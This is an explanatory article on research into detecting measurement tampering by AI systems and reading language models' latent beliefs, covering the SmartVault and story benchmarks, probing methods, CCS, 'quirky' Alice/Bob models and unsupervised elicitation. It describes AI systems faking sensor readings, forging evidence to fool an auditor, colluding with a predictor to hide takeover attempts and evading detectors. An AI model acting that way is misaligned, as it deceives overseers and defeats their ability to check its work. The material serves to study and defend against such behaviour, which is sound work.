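The simplest of their datasets turns the SmartVault into short Python programs. The vault is an object that holds a list, which starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run some code. Three measurements then check whether the shiniest item has a shine of 5, whether the hardest item has a hardness of 5, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. A diamond passes all three checks. The ground truth is whether a diamond object is still in the list.

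In the examples below, whenever the robber acts, it runs the same command, which removes the last item in the list.

| Case | Protector's code | What the robber takes | What is left | Shine, hardness, print-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real positive | Adds shiny glass after the diamond | The glass | The diamond | Good, good, good |
| Negative | Does nothing | The diamond | Nothing | Bad, bad, bad |
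| Fake positive | Puts a hard rock before the diamond, makes the shine check always return 5, and makes the vault always print as if it held a diamond | The diamond | The rock | Good, good, good |

In the fake positive, the rock is as hard as a diamond, so it passes the hardness check without any change to the code. The protector has to fake the other two measurements separately. If it had forgotten the print-out, shine and hardness would still look good, but the print-out would show a rock. An ordinary theft makes all three measurements bad together, so anyone who saw this mixed result would know that something odd had happened, without reading the code.

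A programmer can work out what these programs do, but they stand in for actions too complicated for anyone to follow. To imitate that situation, Roger and colleagues hide the ground truth from their detectors during training.

### Why tampering might leave traces

The better an AI is at tampering, the less evidence its failed attempts leave. Suppose the outcome is bad and an AI tries to fake three measurements, each with an independent probability q of success. It fakes all three with probability q³ and leaves a mix of good and bad results with probability 3q(1 − q). At q = 0.8 the probabilities are 51% and 48%, so there is almost one mixed result for every perfect fake. At q = 0.99 they are 97% and 3%.

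A more skilled AI therefore leaves fewer examples to learn from, and training that rewards good-looking measurements pushes it to leave fewer still. Roger and colleagues suggest two ways to get more. People could write examples of partial tampering, since they can probably fake one measurement even where they could not fake them all. Developers could also train a version of the model to tamper, with a weaker penalty for contradictory measurements, in an environment where it can do little damage.

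Some kinds of tampering may leave no evidence even when they fail. Roger and colleagues are also unsure whether it is fully coherent to say that any tampering strategy could "plausibly" have left evidence. A probe could use this property of the world only if it showed up inside the model that predicts the measurements, so that the model's activations for a perfect fake and a botched one had something in common.

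The Alignment Research Center (ARC) argues in *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* that a model normally predicts coherent sensor readings because it predicts that the sensors reflect a coherent world, whereas readings from tampered sensors are coherent because somebody designed them to look that way.

Roger and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary robot called Rob, who understands how the predictor works on easy examples but cannot answer a question about diamonds unless someone defines "diamond" in terms of inputs and measurements. Rob studies the computation that leads the predictor to predict a good shine reading, then tries to guess the other two measurements. If the diamond is there, he finds the intermediate result that accompanies three good readings on easy examples, so he expects the other two to be good too. If the protector has overwritten the shine check,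 he finds an unfamiliar computation and cannot tell what the other measurements will be.

This works only if the predictor computes something like "the diamond is there" once and uses the result for all three measurements, and if it does so in the same way on hard examples as on easy ones. Neither condition is certain to hold. Mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for outputs that a model produces by an unusual internal process, builds on the same idea.

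### Four datasets with a hidden ground truth

Each of the four datasets has a trusted set, where every measurement matches the ground truth, and a broader, harder untrusted set, where some measurements may be fake. Developers might end up with such data if they first trained an AI to imitate people, while they could still follow its actions, and then lost that ability after training it with reinforcement learning.

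The trusted set contains no examples of tampering, even labelled ones. Roger and colleagues left these out because the labels would have to come from an extra source, such as human judgement, and they want methods that still work when the AI can fool that source too.

| Dataset | What the model reads | Measurements | Ground truth | Trusted set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | A program that acts on the vault | Shine, hardness and print-out | A diamond is in the list | Programs built only from 29 easy code templates |
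| Generated stories | A story in which an AI plans how to reach a profit target | What an auditor would conclude from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transaction records | The account really holds the money | Stories in very simple English, from a smaller range of prompts |
| Text properties | A text and a list of conditional rules for rewriting it | Whether the rewritten text seems to contain positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | The condition in the last rule holds | Texts whose rules include none of the modifications designed to imitate the last rule |
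| Function correctness | A programming problem, 5 to 10 tests and a function | The result of each test | The function is correct | Functions of at most four lines, without any incorrect ones that pass some of the tests |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and answered questions about them to produce the measurements and the ground truth. In one fake positive, the AI plans to forge the bank's website, trick the auditor into using it and invent a network of customers with synthetic voices. Roger and colleagues made the task harder by having some AIs earn real profits through hacking or forgery, so that mentions of crime alone do not reveal tampering. In other stories, outsiders try to make a successful AI look like a failure.

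The text dataset is the most contrived. If the last rule's condition holds, the rewrite adds joy, confident predictions and a disguised reference to a film. Other rules may add hopeful anticipation, a discussion of prediction markets and a reference to an action film. When they add all three, all three measurements are good even though the last rule's condition does not hold.

In the diamond training data, 40% of the 20,000 untrusted examples are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three bad measurements and 15% have mixed measurements. There are therefore three mixed examples for every two fake positives. In the simple model above, an AI that succeeded in tampering with each measurement about 73% of the time would produce this ratio, so the dataset represents an AI that is fairly bad at tampering.

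Only the diamond and story datasets have both kinds of structure the argument requires. In the text dataset, measurements often disagree by chance. In the function dataset, an honest mistake can make a function fail some tests and pass others, so mixed results are weak evidence of tampering.

Roger and colleagues score detectors by their real-versus-fake AUROC, the probability that a random real positive scores higher than a random fake positive. A high score here means that the outcome probably occurred, so scores run the opposite way from those of a coup probe. A detector that only outputs whether all measurements are good gives real and fake positives the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5. The measure leaves out negatives because developers can already see that something went wrong in those cases.

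The diamond test is easier than it sounds because the researchers removed from the validation set every case in which the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good without it. These cases made up half of the generated data. The researchers removed them because a detector of tampering and a detector of diamonds can both remove the incentive to tamper, and they did not want to penalise either. But this means the test does not penalise a detector that mistakes harmless interference for a successful fake, and in use such a detector might reject a lot of good work.

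### Turning a measurement predictor into a detector

All of the techniques start from a pretrained language model to which the researchers attach small probes. One probe predicts each measurement mᵢ, which is 1 if good and 0 if bad. (The function dataset has a varying number of tests, so there a single probe predicts all of them.) A further probe, at the end of the text, predicts the aggregate g, which is 1 only if every mᵢ is 1. For a predicted probability p and a target t, the loss is

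L(p, t) = −t log p − (1 − t) log(1 − p)

which is small when p is close to t. Below, p₀ is the output of the probe at the end of the text, T is the trusted set and U the untrusted set. T⁺ and U⁺ are the examples in each whose measurements are all good, U⁻ are the untrusted examples with at least one bad measurement, and M are the untrusted examples with mixed measurements.

There are two baselines. Fine-tuning on the trusted set adjusts the whole model to minimise

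mean over T of L(p₀, g)

Every label is correct here, because on trusted examples g matches the ground truth. The method works if the model finds the ground truth easier to compute than the aggregate and so learns the former. Fine-tuning on the untrusted set uses all the data and all the measurements:

mean over T and U of [L(p₀, g) + Σᵢ L(pᵢ, mᵢ)]

This gives every fake positive the wrong label. The resulting model can still partly separate real positives from fake ones if it assigns a lower probability to good measurements when they depend on tampering. It mainly serves as a measurement predictor that most of the other techniques build on.

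For the trusted-set probe, the researchers leave that predictor unchanged and train a new probe on its activations with the first of these losses. The probe could learn either "the diamond is there" or "all measurements are good", because the two coincide on the trusted set. This is a small-scale version of the choice between the direct translator and the human simulator. The predictor certainly has a direction for "all measurements are good", because the researchers trained it to have one.

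Probing for evidence of tampering avoids asking about the diamond. It minimises

mean over T and M of L(p₀, c)

where c is 1 if the measurements agree and 0 if they are mixed. All trusted examples therefore count as clean, including those in which the robber took the diamond, and the untrusted examples with contradictory measurements count as tampered. The training data contain no fake positives. The hope is that a successful fake looks more like a failed one than like honest activity. Roger and colleagues also tried adding the untrusted examples whose measurements were all good, labelled as clean, but this did not work. Some of those examples are fakes, so the probe learns from wrong labels.

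Dirtiness probing relies on fakes being stranger than real successes. It minimises

mean over T⁺ and U⁺ of L(p₀, s)

where s is 1 for trusted examples and 0 for untrusted ones. Real and fake positives from the untrusted set have the same label, so the technique can separate them only if more of the real ones resemble trusted examples. The diamond training data have 2,500 trusted positives, 8,000 untrusted real positives and 2,000 fakes. Suppose half of the real positives look just like trusted ones, and nothing distinguishes the other half from fakes. The best classifier would give the first 4,000 a score of 2,500/(2,500 + 4,000), or 0.38, and everything else untrusted a score of 0. Its real-versus-fake AUROC would be 0.75.

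Real and fake positives have the same aggregate measurement, so a probe that separates them should not depend on it. In probing after concept erasure, the researchers compute the difference d between the mean activations of U⁺ and U⁻, and use the previous section's formula to delete that direction from every activation. They then train a probe on the trusted set to predict g from what remains. Deleting the direction of an ordinary trained classifier instead did not work.

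A toy case shows how deleting the aggregate can help. Suppose activations have one coordinate for "all measurements are good" and another for "the diamond is there". Real positives are at (1, 1), fake positives at (1, 0) and negatives at (0, 0). If 80% of the untrusted positives are real, d is (1, 0.8), and deleting it leaves only the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 1). Along that direction, real positives score 0.2, negatives 0 and fake positives −0.8. A probe that learns from trusted examples to put positives above negatives will also put fakes at the bottom, even though the trusted examples include no fakes. But the gap it learns from is only 0.2, which noise could easily hide. If only 20% of the untrusted positives were real, the gap would be 0.8.

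Exclusion fine-tuning retrains the whole model. It keeps training the individual predictions on all examples, but trains the aggregate prediction only on T and U⁻:

mean over T and U⁻ of L(p₀, g) + mean over T and U of Σᵢ L(pᵢ, mᵢ)

(This leaves out details of the weighting. One sentence in the paper describes the exclusion the other way round, but the formula and the appendix match this version.) The untrusted positives, where the aggregate may be misleading, no longer influence its prediction. If the model computes both "the diamond is there" and various clues to tampering, the connection from the clues to the aggregate should fade, while the connection from "the diamond is there" should survive. This does not work if the model computes the measurements differently on easy and hard examples.

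### Good results on two datasets and poor ones on two

For each dataset, Roger and colleagues used the smallest model that predicted the measurements reasonably well, from 350 million parameters for diamonds to 7 billion for the text dataset. They compared the techniques with a ground-truth probe, trained on labels that they withheld from the detectors. The table also shows how well each model predicted the measurements.

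| Dataset | AUROC for individual measurements / the aggregate | Results for tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond | 0.97 / 0.93 | Tampering-evidence probing, dirtiness probing, concept erasure and exclusion fine-tuning all beat both baselines |
| Generated stories | 0.92 / 0.91 | Tampering-evidence probing did best, with dirtiness probing and concept erasure somewhat worse; exclusion fine-tuning and the baselines failed |
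| Text properties | 0.84 / 0.75 | Tampering-evidence and dirtiness probing beat the baselines but stayed well below the ground-truth probe |
| Function correctness | 0.77 / 0.80 | The baselines beat exclusion fine-tuning and the probing techniques |

Roger and colleagues write in their discussion of the diamond results that none of the four techniques comes close to the ground-truth probe, but their summary table lists all four as coming close. For the 350-million-parameter model, they give an AUROC of 0.93 for tampering-evidence probing, 0.91 for dirtiness probing and 0.89 for exclusion fine-tuning. Since no detector can score above 1, the best technique was at most 0.07 below the ground-truth probe. That is a small difference in AUROC, but it could be a large difference in errors. If the ground-truth probe scored 0.99, the best technique ranked seven times as many pairs in the wrong order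 as the probe did.

A later replication narrows the gap. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) reran tampering-evidence probing and got 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they cite from the original work. They suspect the scores rose because of small differences in how the measurement predictors were initialised and in the order of the training data, and they warn against comparing the results directly. Even so, an increase from 0.86 to 0.96 with nominally the same technique suggests that small differences between techniques are weak evidence that one is better.

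The 2023 story results could clearly have been better, because the ground-truth probe was almost perfect on that dataset. Probes trained on the trusted set scored well below 0.5 there, so they tended to rank fakes above real successes. Roger and colleagues conclude that some feature that separates real successes from fakes goes against the natural generalisation from the trusted set. These probes may have learned something like "the auditor will be satisfied". An AI that spends the whole story forging evidence may satisfy an auditor more reliably than one with a risky business plan.

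In the diamond experiments, performance was about the same on programs that used only code templates the researchers had kept out of training. Tampering-evidence and dirtiness probing stayed accurate when the researchers changed the proportions of real and fake positives. Concept erasure did better than both when fakes were common relative to real positives, as the toy case above suggests.

In another test, Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and symbols, and the words common in the templates, with arbitrary letters. The model's AUROC for predicting measurements fell by only 0.01 to 0.02, and the tampering results barely changed. Roger and colleagues take this as a hint that the models mostly find patterns in the data rather than apply what they know about code. The argument for the approach assumes that the model understands what the actions do, so results from a detector that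 picks up regularities in 105 handwritten templates may be weak evidence of how the approach would work on such a model.

On the text and function datasets, the models also had trouble predicting the measurements. A model that can barely predict whether a test will pass contains little information about tampering for a probe to find, and Roger and colleagues attribute most of the failure on the function dataset to this. They cannot tell how much of the remaining failure is due to weak techniques and how much to datasets that lack the structure of real tampering. They used the hidden labels only to choose which techniques to include in the main paper, but this may make those techniques look slightly better than they are.

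### A probe for evidence that people would notice

The best technique, probing for evidence of tampering, failed when Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor's measurements would be inconsistent and whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe had apparently learned to detect whether the overseer would find evidence of tampering, rather than whether there was tampering. These differ on a perfect fake, where there is tampering but the overseer would find no evidence of it.

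This is the human simulator problem again. People saw the contradiction in every training example, so a probe that predicts what people will see fits the examples as well as one that detects tampering. Adding the passage to the stories is unrealistic, but a capable AI planning to deceive an auditor would have good reason to represent whether the auditor will notice.

The researchers also trained a whole model from scratch to predict evidence of tampering, instead of training a probe on the measurement predictor. Some versions reached an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 on the altered stories. The researchers think predicting measurements had made the predictor attend to whether anyone would find evidence. Retraining the whole predictor after it had learned this worked no better than training a probe.

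Daniels and colleagues tested a method that needs no failed tampering. It trains two classifiers that both fit the trusted set, and then drives them apart on untrusted examples without using the measurements of those examples. If classifier A gives a probability p_A that the outcome occurred and classifier B gives p_B, the method picks the untrusted examples with the highest values of

(1 − p_A) · p_B

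and trains A to answer "no" and B to answer "yes" on them. Repeating this should turn A into a detector of the real outcome and B into a predictor of good measurements. The researchers have to guess a minimum share of examples on which the two should disagree. They used 10%, which was close to the true share of fake positives.

On diamonds, the method's AUROC was within 0.01 of that of tampering-evidence probing. On stories, it did much better than the baselines, but tampering-evidence probing was still best. The method is therefore a possible fallback against an AI so skilled that it never leaves a contradiction. However, it is sensitive to the guessed share, and the two classifiers can learn to disagree about something irrelevant.

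Few other researchers have used the benchmark, and both studies tested models of at most a few billion parameters on tampering that the experimenters had written or commissioned. METR's *MALT* (2025) now provides more realistic material, with 10,919 labelled transcripts from 21 models working as agents on software and research tasks. About 7,200 of the transcripts are public. Testing tampering detection on such transcripts would also require several measurements of each outcome and a set of cases where those measurements are known to be free of tampering.

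### A narrower problem than supervising stronger models

Tampering detection is a special case of weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weak supervisor trains a model that understands the situation better than the supervisor does. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by the researchers behind the benchmark, argues that the narrower problem is more likely to be solvable, although a general solution would be more valuable.

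In general, a weak supervisor can be wrong for any reason, including honest confusion about a hard question. In the tampering problem, however, the measurements are good enough to give the right answer unless someone interferes with them. The only errors to detect are therefore the ones the AI causes, and these should share the two kinds of structure described above.

General methods often rely on the truth standing out inside a model, for example because the model's beliefs are more consistent than other things it represents. This assumption looks weak for a model trained on human writing, where what people think may stand out more than what is true, and weaker still for a model trained to predict measurements. But the researchers know of no particular reason why the structure of tampering should disappear in a model that predicts measurements.

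The argument depends on having measurements that are reliable unless someone tampers with them. One researcher who has used the benchmark doubts that developers can build such measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI systems to do. Roger and colleagues are more optimistic about tasks with concrete, short-term results. For example, developers can measure whether a power plant generates electricity, and an AI that merely bought electricity elsewhere or hacked the meters would have to disturb some of the measurements.

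They accept that some work does not divide up in this way. If people can recognise good alignment research only once it has solved the whole problem, weekly measurements cannot show whether an AI's intermediate results are any good. Even perfect tampering detection would then miss an AI that deliberately did poor research, because the AI would have nothing to tamper with. The method can therefore help with actions that people cannot judge only if they can measure the outcomes.

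An AI could also do damage outside the part of the world that the developers measure. Defenders of the approach reply that an AI that needs many actions to leave its assigned area will disturb something measurable on the way. That reply does not cover an AI that can escape in a few actions.

Critics have also found the concept of measurement tampering too vague. Suppose an AI fakes the appearance of a diamond in a vault. If the developers defined the reward as "a diamond seems to be in the vault", the AI exploited a bad definition. If they defined it as "a diamond is in the vault", the AI corrupted the inputs to the reward. Roger and colleagues say measurement tampering can be either. They require only that the measurements be too robust to all fail together by chance.

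Nobody has a precise test for whether a dataset has the right structure, so when a technique fails, its supporters can blame the dataset, as Roger and colleagues partly do for the text and function results. Developers would also struggle to tell in advance whether their own measurements were the kind that make the method work.

If hackers attack the sensors and the AI successfully defends them, the final readings are accurate, but there was a real chance that the measurements would contradict each other. A detector that responds to this chance cannot distinguish the AI's defence from a successful fake, and training the AI against the detector could teach it not to defend the sensors.

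### Checking predicted measurements before an action

Measurements normally arrive after an action, which is too late if the action can cause a catastrophe. But after training, the detectors described above don't need the actual measurements. They read a model's activations as it processes a description of the actions and predicts what the measurements will be. Roger and colleagues therefore suggest that developers could run the check before the actions are taken.

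In the power plant, the AI would propose a command sequence, and a predictor would estimate the resulting readings for output, temperature and pressure. The system would block any sequence with bad predicted readings. For the rest, a probe on the predictor would check whether the good readings depended on tampering, and the plant would carry out only the sequences that passed both checks. Nobody would have to understand the commands. The developers could keep training the predictor on real readings, and could build it from the same model that proposes the commands, so that it has as much knowledge as that model.

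Having people review the predicted consequences of every action would take too much work. To reduce the work, the predictor could estimate what reviewers would conclude, and the system could use such estimates for every action.

Such a check needs a threshold. In the diamond experiment, Roger and colleagues fitted two bell curves to the scores of all untrusted positives, treated the lower curve as the fakes, and set a threshold that should let 5% of fakes through. The thresholds actually let through 3.8% of fakes for tampering-evidence probing and 3.5% for dirtiness probing. They chose these thresholds without labels, which is encouraging, but they warn that this might be harder with real data, where the scores could form more than two clusters.

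A miss rate of about 4% might be acceptable during training, where an occasional undetected fake does limited harm and developers mainly need to avoid systematically rewarding tampering. But a catastrophic action would have a 4% chance of getting through even if the misses were random. If the misses were instead the attempts the model had worked out how to hide, all of those attempts would get through, and the average miss rate on ordinary data would be the same.

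Roger and colleagues themselves point out that a predictor accurate on average can still fail on rare inputs. If the predictor is a version of the model that proposes the actions, the two might collude. The detector's errors would then coincide with takeover attempts, so it would add little protection. They say countermeasures might exist, but it is unclear whether these would work.

Training against the detector could create the same problem without any collusion. If developers lower the AI's reward whenever the detector detects tampering, they favour honest work but also any tampering that the detector misses. One critic expects the best remaining strategy to have most of the effects of tampering while falling just outside what the detector recognises. Supporters hope that tampering is so distinct inside the model that a fixed detector will keep working, at least where people have the budget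 to examine many measurements. The 2023 experiments do not settle this, because the fakes came from templates and prompts, and nothing was trying to evade the detectors.

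## The case for reading the model's own beliefs

Detecting measurement tampering requires measurements that are right unless someone interferes with them, and developers will not always have such measurements. Suppose an AI proposes a sequence of commands for a power plant, and no instrument would show whether the commands leave a hidden crack in a turbine blade. People cannot judge the commands, but the model that wrote them may well represent their effects. Some researchers therefore want a probe that reads the model's beliefs directly. They would look for a direction in the activations that separates what the model takes to be true from what it takes to be false, and then apply it to questions no person can answer.

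Reading the model's own beliefs works only if the model knows the answer and training finds "this is true" more easily than "a person would think this is true". Researchers have tried to find the truth direction using logical consistency, labelled answers to easy questions, or both.

### Consistency in place of labels

A model that imitates human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one rewarded by human raters may learn to write falsehoods the raters miss. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore wanted a truth probe that needed neither human labels nor the model's own answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. It has four steps.

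1. Write out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No".
2. Run both texts through the model and record the activation at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No". Otherwise a probe could simply detect which word the text ends with.
4. Train a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true.

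Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. The loss is

loss = mean over questions of { [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)² }

The consistency term, in square brackets, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, a probe could minimise it by giving every text a probability of 0.5, which would be useless. The confidence term, min(p⁺, p⁻)², is small only if at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0. A probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that gives both 0.5 has a loss of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If both probabilities are 0, the confidence term is also 0, but the consistency term is 1.

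After training, the probe answers "Yes" if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5. The loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that swapped the two probabilities on every question would have the same loss. Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy on the test questions, so they did use the labels, but only for this one binary choice.

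The tests of CCS covered six language models and ten datasets, with questions about film reviews, news topics, short passages and common sense. The averages exclude one model because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time after a correction for their bias towards one label, and a probe trained on the correct labels was right 83.7% of the time. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap in accuracy between the models' answers and the supervised probe.

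The more relevant test was whether CCS still worked when the model's answers got worse. Burns and colleagues put a list of wrongly answered questions in front of each prompt. Most of the models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy on it went from 82.1% to 83.8%. CCS may therefore be able to find the right answer in a model's activations when its output is wrong, but a list of correctly answered questions had much the same effect on UnifiedQA, so the unusual format may have lowered its accuracy more than the errors did. CCS was also robust only when it read activations from the encoder, the earlier half of the network. On activations from the later half, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%.

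The consistency loss may not contribute much to the accuracy. Burns and colleagues also tried using the first principal component of the differences between the "Yes" and "No" activations, which is the direction along which these differences vary most. This method ignores consistency but still reached 70.1% accuracy. They concluded that truth is a prominent feature of the activations and therefore easy to find.

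### Other features that satisfy the loss

If both methods find whatever is most prominent, they work only when truth is the most prominent thing. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss itself does not favour truth. Take any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, equal to 1 for some and 0 for the rest. A probe with p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a consistency term of

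[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

and a confidence term of min(h, 1 − h)² = 0, since one of the two numbers is always 0. The loss is as low as it can be, whatever h is.

In the SmartVault, h could be "a person who saw the footage would say the diamond is there". When a robber swaps in a perfect fake, a probe for human opinion gives "Yes, the diamond is there" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0, while a truth probe gives them 0 and 1. Both probes have a loss of zero. Stricter consistency rules would not help much in telling the probes apart, since a sensible person's beliefs obey most of them too.

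The proof shows only that such probes exist. They may not be linear, and training may not find them. To reach a low loss, the probe needs a direction that distinguishes the "Yes" version of a question from its "No" version. A fact about the question, such as which film it concerns, is the same in both versions, so it doesn't help. But whether the answer agrees with what Alice thinks does differ between them, and a model might well represent that.

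Farquhar and colleagues tested this on film reviews with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind. They added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and did badly on the sentiment of the review itself. In a cruder version, each prompt ended with a randomly chosen word, "Banana" or "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), while the principal-component method detected the random word well. The researchers also trained CCS from 50 random starting points, and many of the resulting probes predicted the word perfectly.

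These insertions are artificial, and a subtler one gave weaker results. Farquhar and colleagues wrote prompts in which Alice, who dislikes capitalism, always misclassifies texts about companies. The prompts didn't include her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes still predicted her wrong answer for companies, but the other unsupervised methods mostly classified the topic correctly. The researchers concede that the probes in the film-review experiment may only detect whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's sentence matches the one at the end of the prompt, rather than track her opinion.

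Burns has argued that only a few features of a model will look like truth in this way, so researchers could list them and work out which one represents the model's own view. Farquhar and colleagues expect many such features. They argue that a model can better predict text from the internet if it represents superstitions and the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

The number of candidate features matters even if nobody can identify the right one. A cautious developer could block an action unless every candidate probe classified it as safe. If each probe wrongly flagged 5% of harmless actions, independently of the others, the developer would block 14% of harmless actions with three probes, 40% with ten, and almost all of them with a few hundred.

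### Labels from easy questions

Labels can exclude some of these features. In easy-to-hard training, researchers train an ordinary supervised probe on questions people can label, then apply it to questions they cannot. If Alice were often wrong on the labelled questions, a probe for her opinion would fit the labels badly. But a probe for what a careful person would say would fit them perfectly, like the human simulator in the SmartVault, so the method works only if training happens to find the truth direction instead.

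In 2023, OpenAI studied the related problem of weak-to-strong generalisation in experiments also led by Collin Burns. The researchers trained a small model on correct answers, then used it in place of human annotators to label examples for a larger model. The larger model generally became more accurate than the small one. The researchers also tried an extra loss term that rewarded the larger model for confident answers, even where these contradicted the small model's labels. With this term, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model at about GPT-2's level came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks.

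The confidence term helped on some tasks, but none of the techniques improved results reliably. As with CCS, the hope is that the large model represents the truth more prominently than the errors. This is more plausible for a particular small model's mistakes, which the large model is unlikely to have learned, than for human mistakes.

### Alice and Bob

To test whether a probe detects a model's knowledge or its upcoming answer, researchers need a model whose answers sometimes contradict its knowledge. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, built 96 such models. They fine-tuned eight language models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 datasets of questions with two possible answers. They trained the models to answer correctly when the name in the prompt was Alice and to make a systematic error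 when it was Bob.

In the addition dataset, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum. Given "32 + 45 = 87", the model should answer "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob. In another dataset, the question is whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, and Bob looks only for words such as "not" and "never". Each dataset has a measure of difficulty, such as the size of the smaller number in a sum. The researchers labelled the easiest quarter of questions easy and the hardest quarter hard.

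They trained probes on Alice's questions, where "this is correct" and "the model will say this" give the same labels. On Bob's questions, the labels differ. In the most demanding test, they trained probes on Alice's easy questions and applied them to Bob's hard ones. This imitates the situation of a developer who can check only simple cases, where the model is honest, and has to rely on the probe for difficult cases, where the model may not be honest.

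Mallen and colleagues report how much of the gap between untruthful and truthful behaviour each probe recovers:

gap recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUROC, measured against the truth, of a probe trained to give Bob's answers in Bob's contexts. On hard questions it averaged 0.53. The ceiling, which comes from a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's contexts, averaged 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, about three quarters of the way from the floor to the ceiling.

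| Probe | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89% | 75% |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | 85% | 72% |
| Logistic regression | 81% | 68% |
| Difference in means | 76% | 69% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 73% | 60% |
| CCS | 66% | 54% |
| First principal component of the differences | 66% | 54% |

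(The probes on contrast pairs read the activations after both possible answers. The other supervised probes read only the end of the prompt, so part of the difference comes from what they see.)

These results are good evidence that a model can carry a usable representation of the correct answer while it gives a wrong one. The choice of layer matters, however, because probes on middle layers tended to track the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the answer the model was about to give. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe's AUROC minus 0.5 was at least 95% of its best value on questions like those it was trained on. A developer could apply this rule without any examples of dishonest answers.

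The table makes the unsupervised methods look better than they are, because the researchers had trained them only on Alice's questions, and for the second column only on her easy ones. Methods that need no labels are useful because they can train on the hard cases as well. When the researchers trained on all the examples, from both names and at every difficulty, CCS recovered only 15% of the gap on Bob's hard questions and the principal-component method recovered 36%. Even then, the researchers used the correct answers to help choose which end of each method's direction meant "true". One likely reason for the low recovery is that, in the mixed data, "what the named person would say" is just as consistent as the truth.

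CCS was also sensitive to wording. With one prompt template, CCS trained on Alice's easy questions recovered 67% of the gap on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. With a mixture of at least ten templates, it recovered none of the gap, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. One advantage of CCS and the principal-component method was that they rarely switched to following the model's output. If they worked well on Alice's easy questions, they usually worked on Bob's hard ones too, whereas supervised probes that did equally well in training varied much more on the hard questions.

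The quirky models make the task easier because Bob's errors follow mechanical rules that his name triggers, and fine-tuning had taught the same model to give the right answers for Alice. The experiment tested whether a probe could find the truth when the model's output was wrong, but it included no cases where a careful person would also be wrong. The results also depend on how researchers create the quirk. The best probe recovered 76% of the gap when they added a small set of new weights, but 69% when they updated all of the model's weights.

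### Three obstacles and two hopes

Unsupervised methods later did much better on standard benchmarks. Internal coherence maximisation (2025) searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. For small training sets, fine-tuning on these labels worked as well as fine-tuning on correct ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, including Roger, argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) that such benchmarks are too easy. They built datasets with three obstacles that developers are likely to meet in practice: a feature that stands out more than truth, a training set in which nearly all the examples have the same label, and questions the model cannot answer. They summarised the work on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised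 Elicitation* (2026).

The paper compared CCS, the principal-component method, an easy-to-hard probe and several ways of prompting the model for an answer, using the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The labelled easy examples were statements about which of two numbers is larger. Two further ideas, the "hopes" in the paper's title, were meant to overcome the obstacles.

One hope was to combine the two kinds of training in a single probe:

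loss = (CCS loss on the unlabelled hard questions) + α · (supervised loss on the labelled easy questions)

where α sets the weight of the easy labels. The CCS term should favour features that are prominent in the hard questions, and the labels should exclude those that have nothing to do with truth. The table shows what each term can exclude in principle.

| What the probe tracks | Fits the easy labels | Low CCS loss on hard questions | Right when people are fooled |
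|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the statement is true | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whether a careful person would believe it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Whether it agrees with one political side | No | Yes | No |
| A quirk of the easy questions | Yes | Usually not | No |

Combining the terms addresses the last two rows but does nothing about the second row, which matters most for cases people cannot judge.

The other hope was that truth would be one of many prominent directions, even if it was not the most prominent. The researchers took 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or principal components, and combined their scores. One version added or subtracted each score depending on whether the direction mostly agreed with those already included. Another weighted each direction by its performance on the easy set, so that a direction with an AUROC of 0.9 there counted 55 times as much as one at chance.

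Unlike the prompting methods, the probes had help that a developer might lack. Canavan and colleagues chose the layer where CCS worked best on ordinary maths problems. For the unsupervised probes, they also chose whichever end of the direction gave the higher AUROC.

#### Features that stand out more than truth

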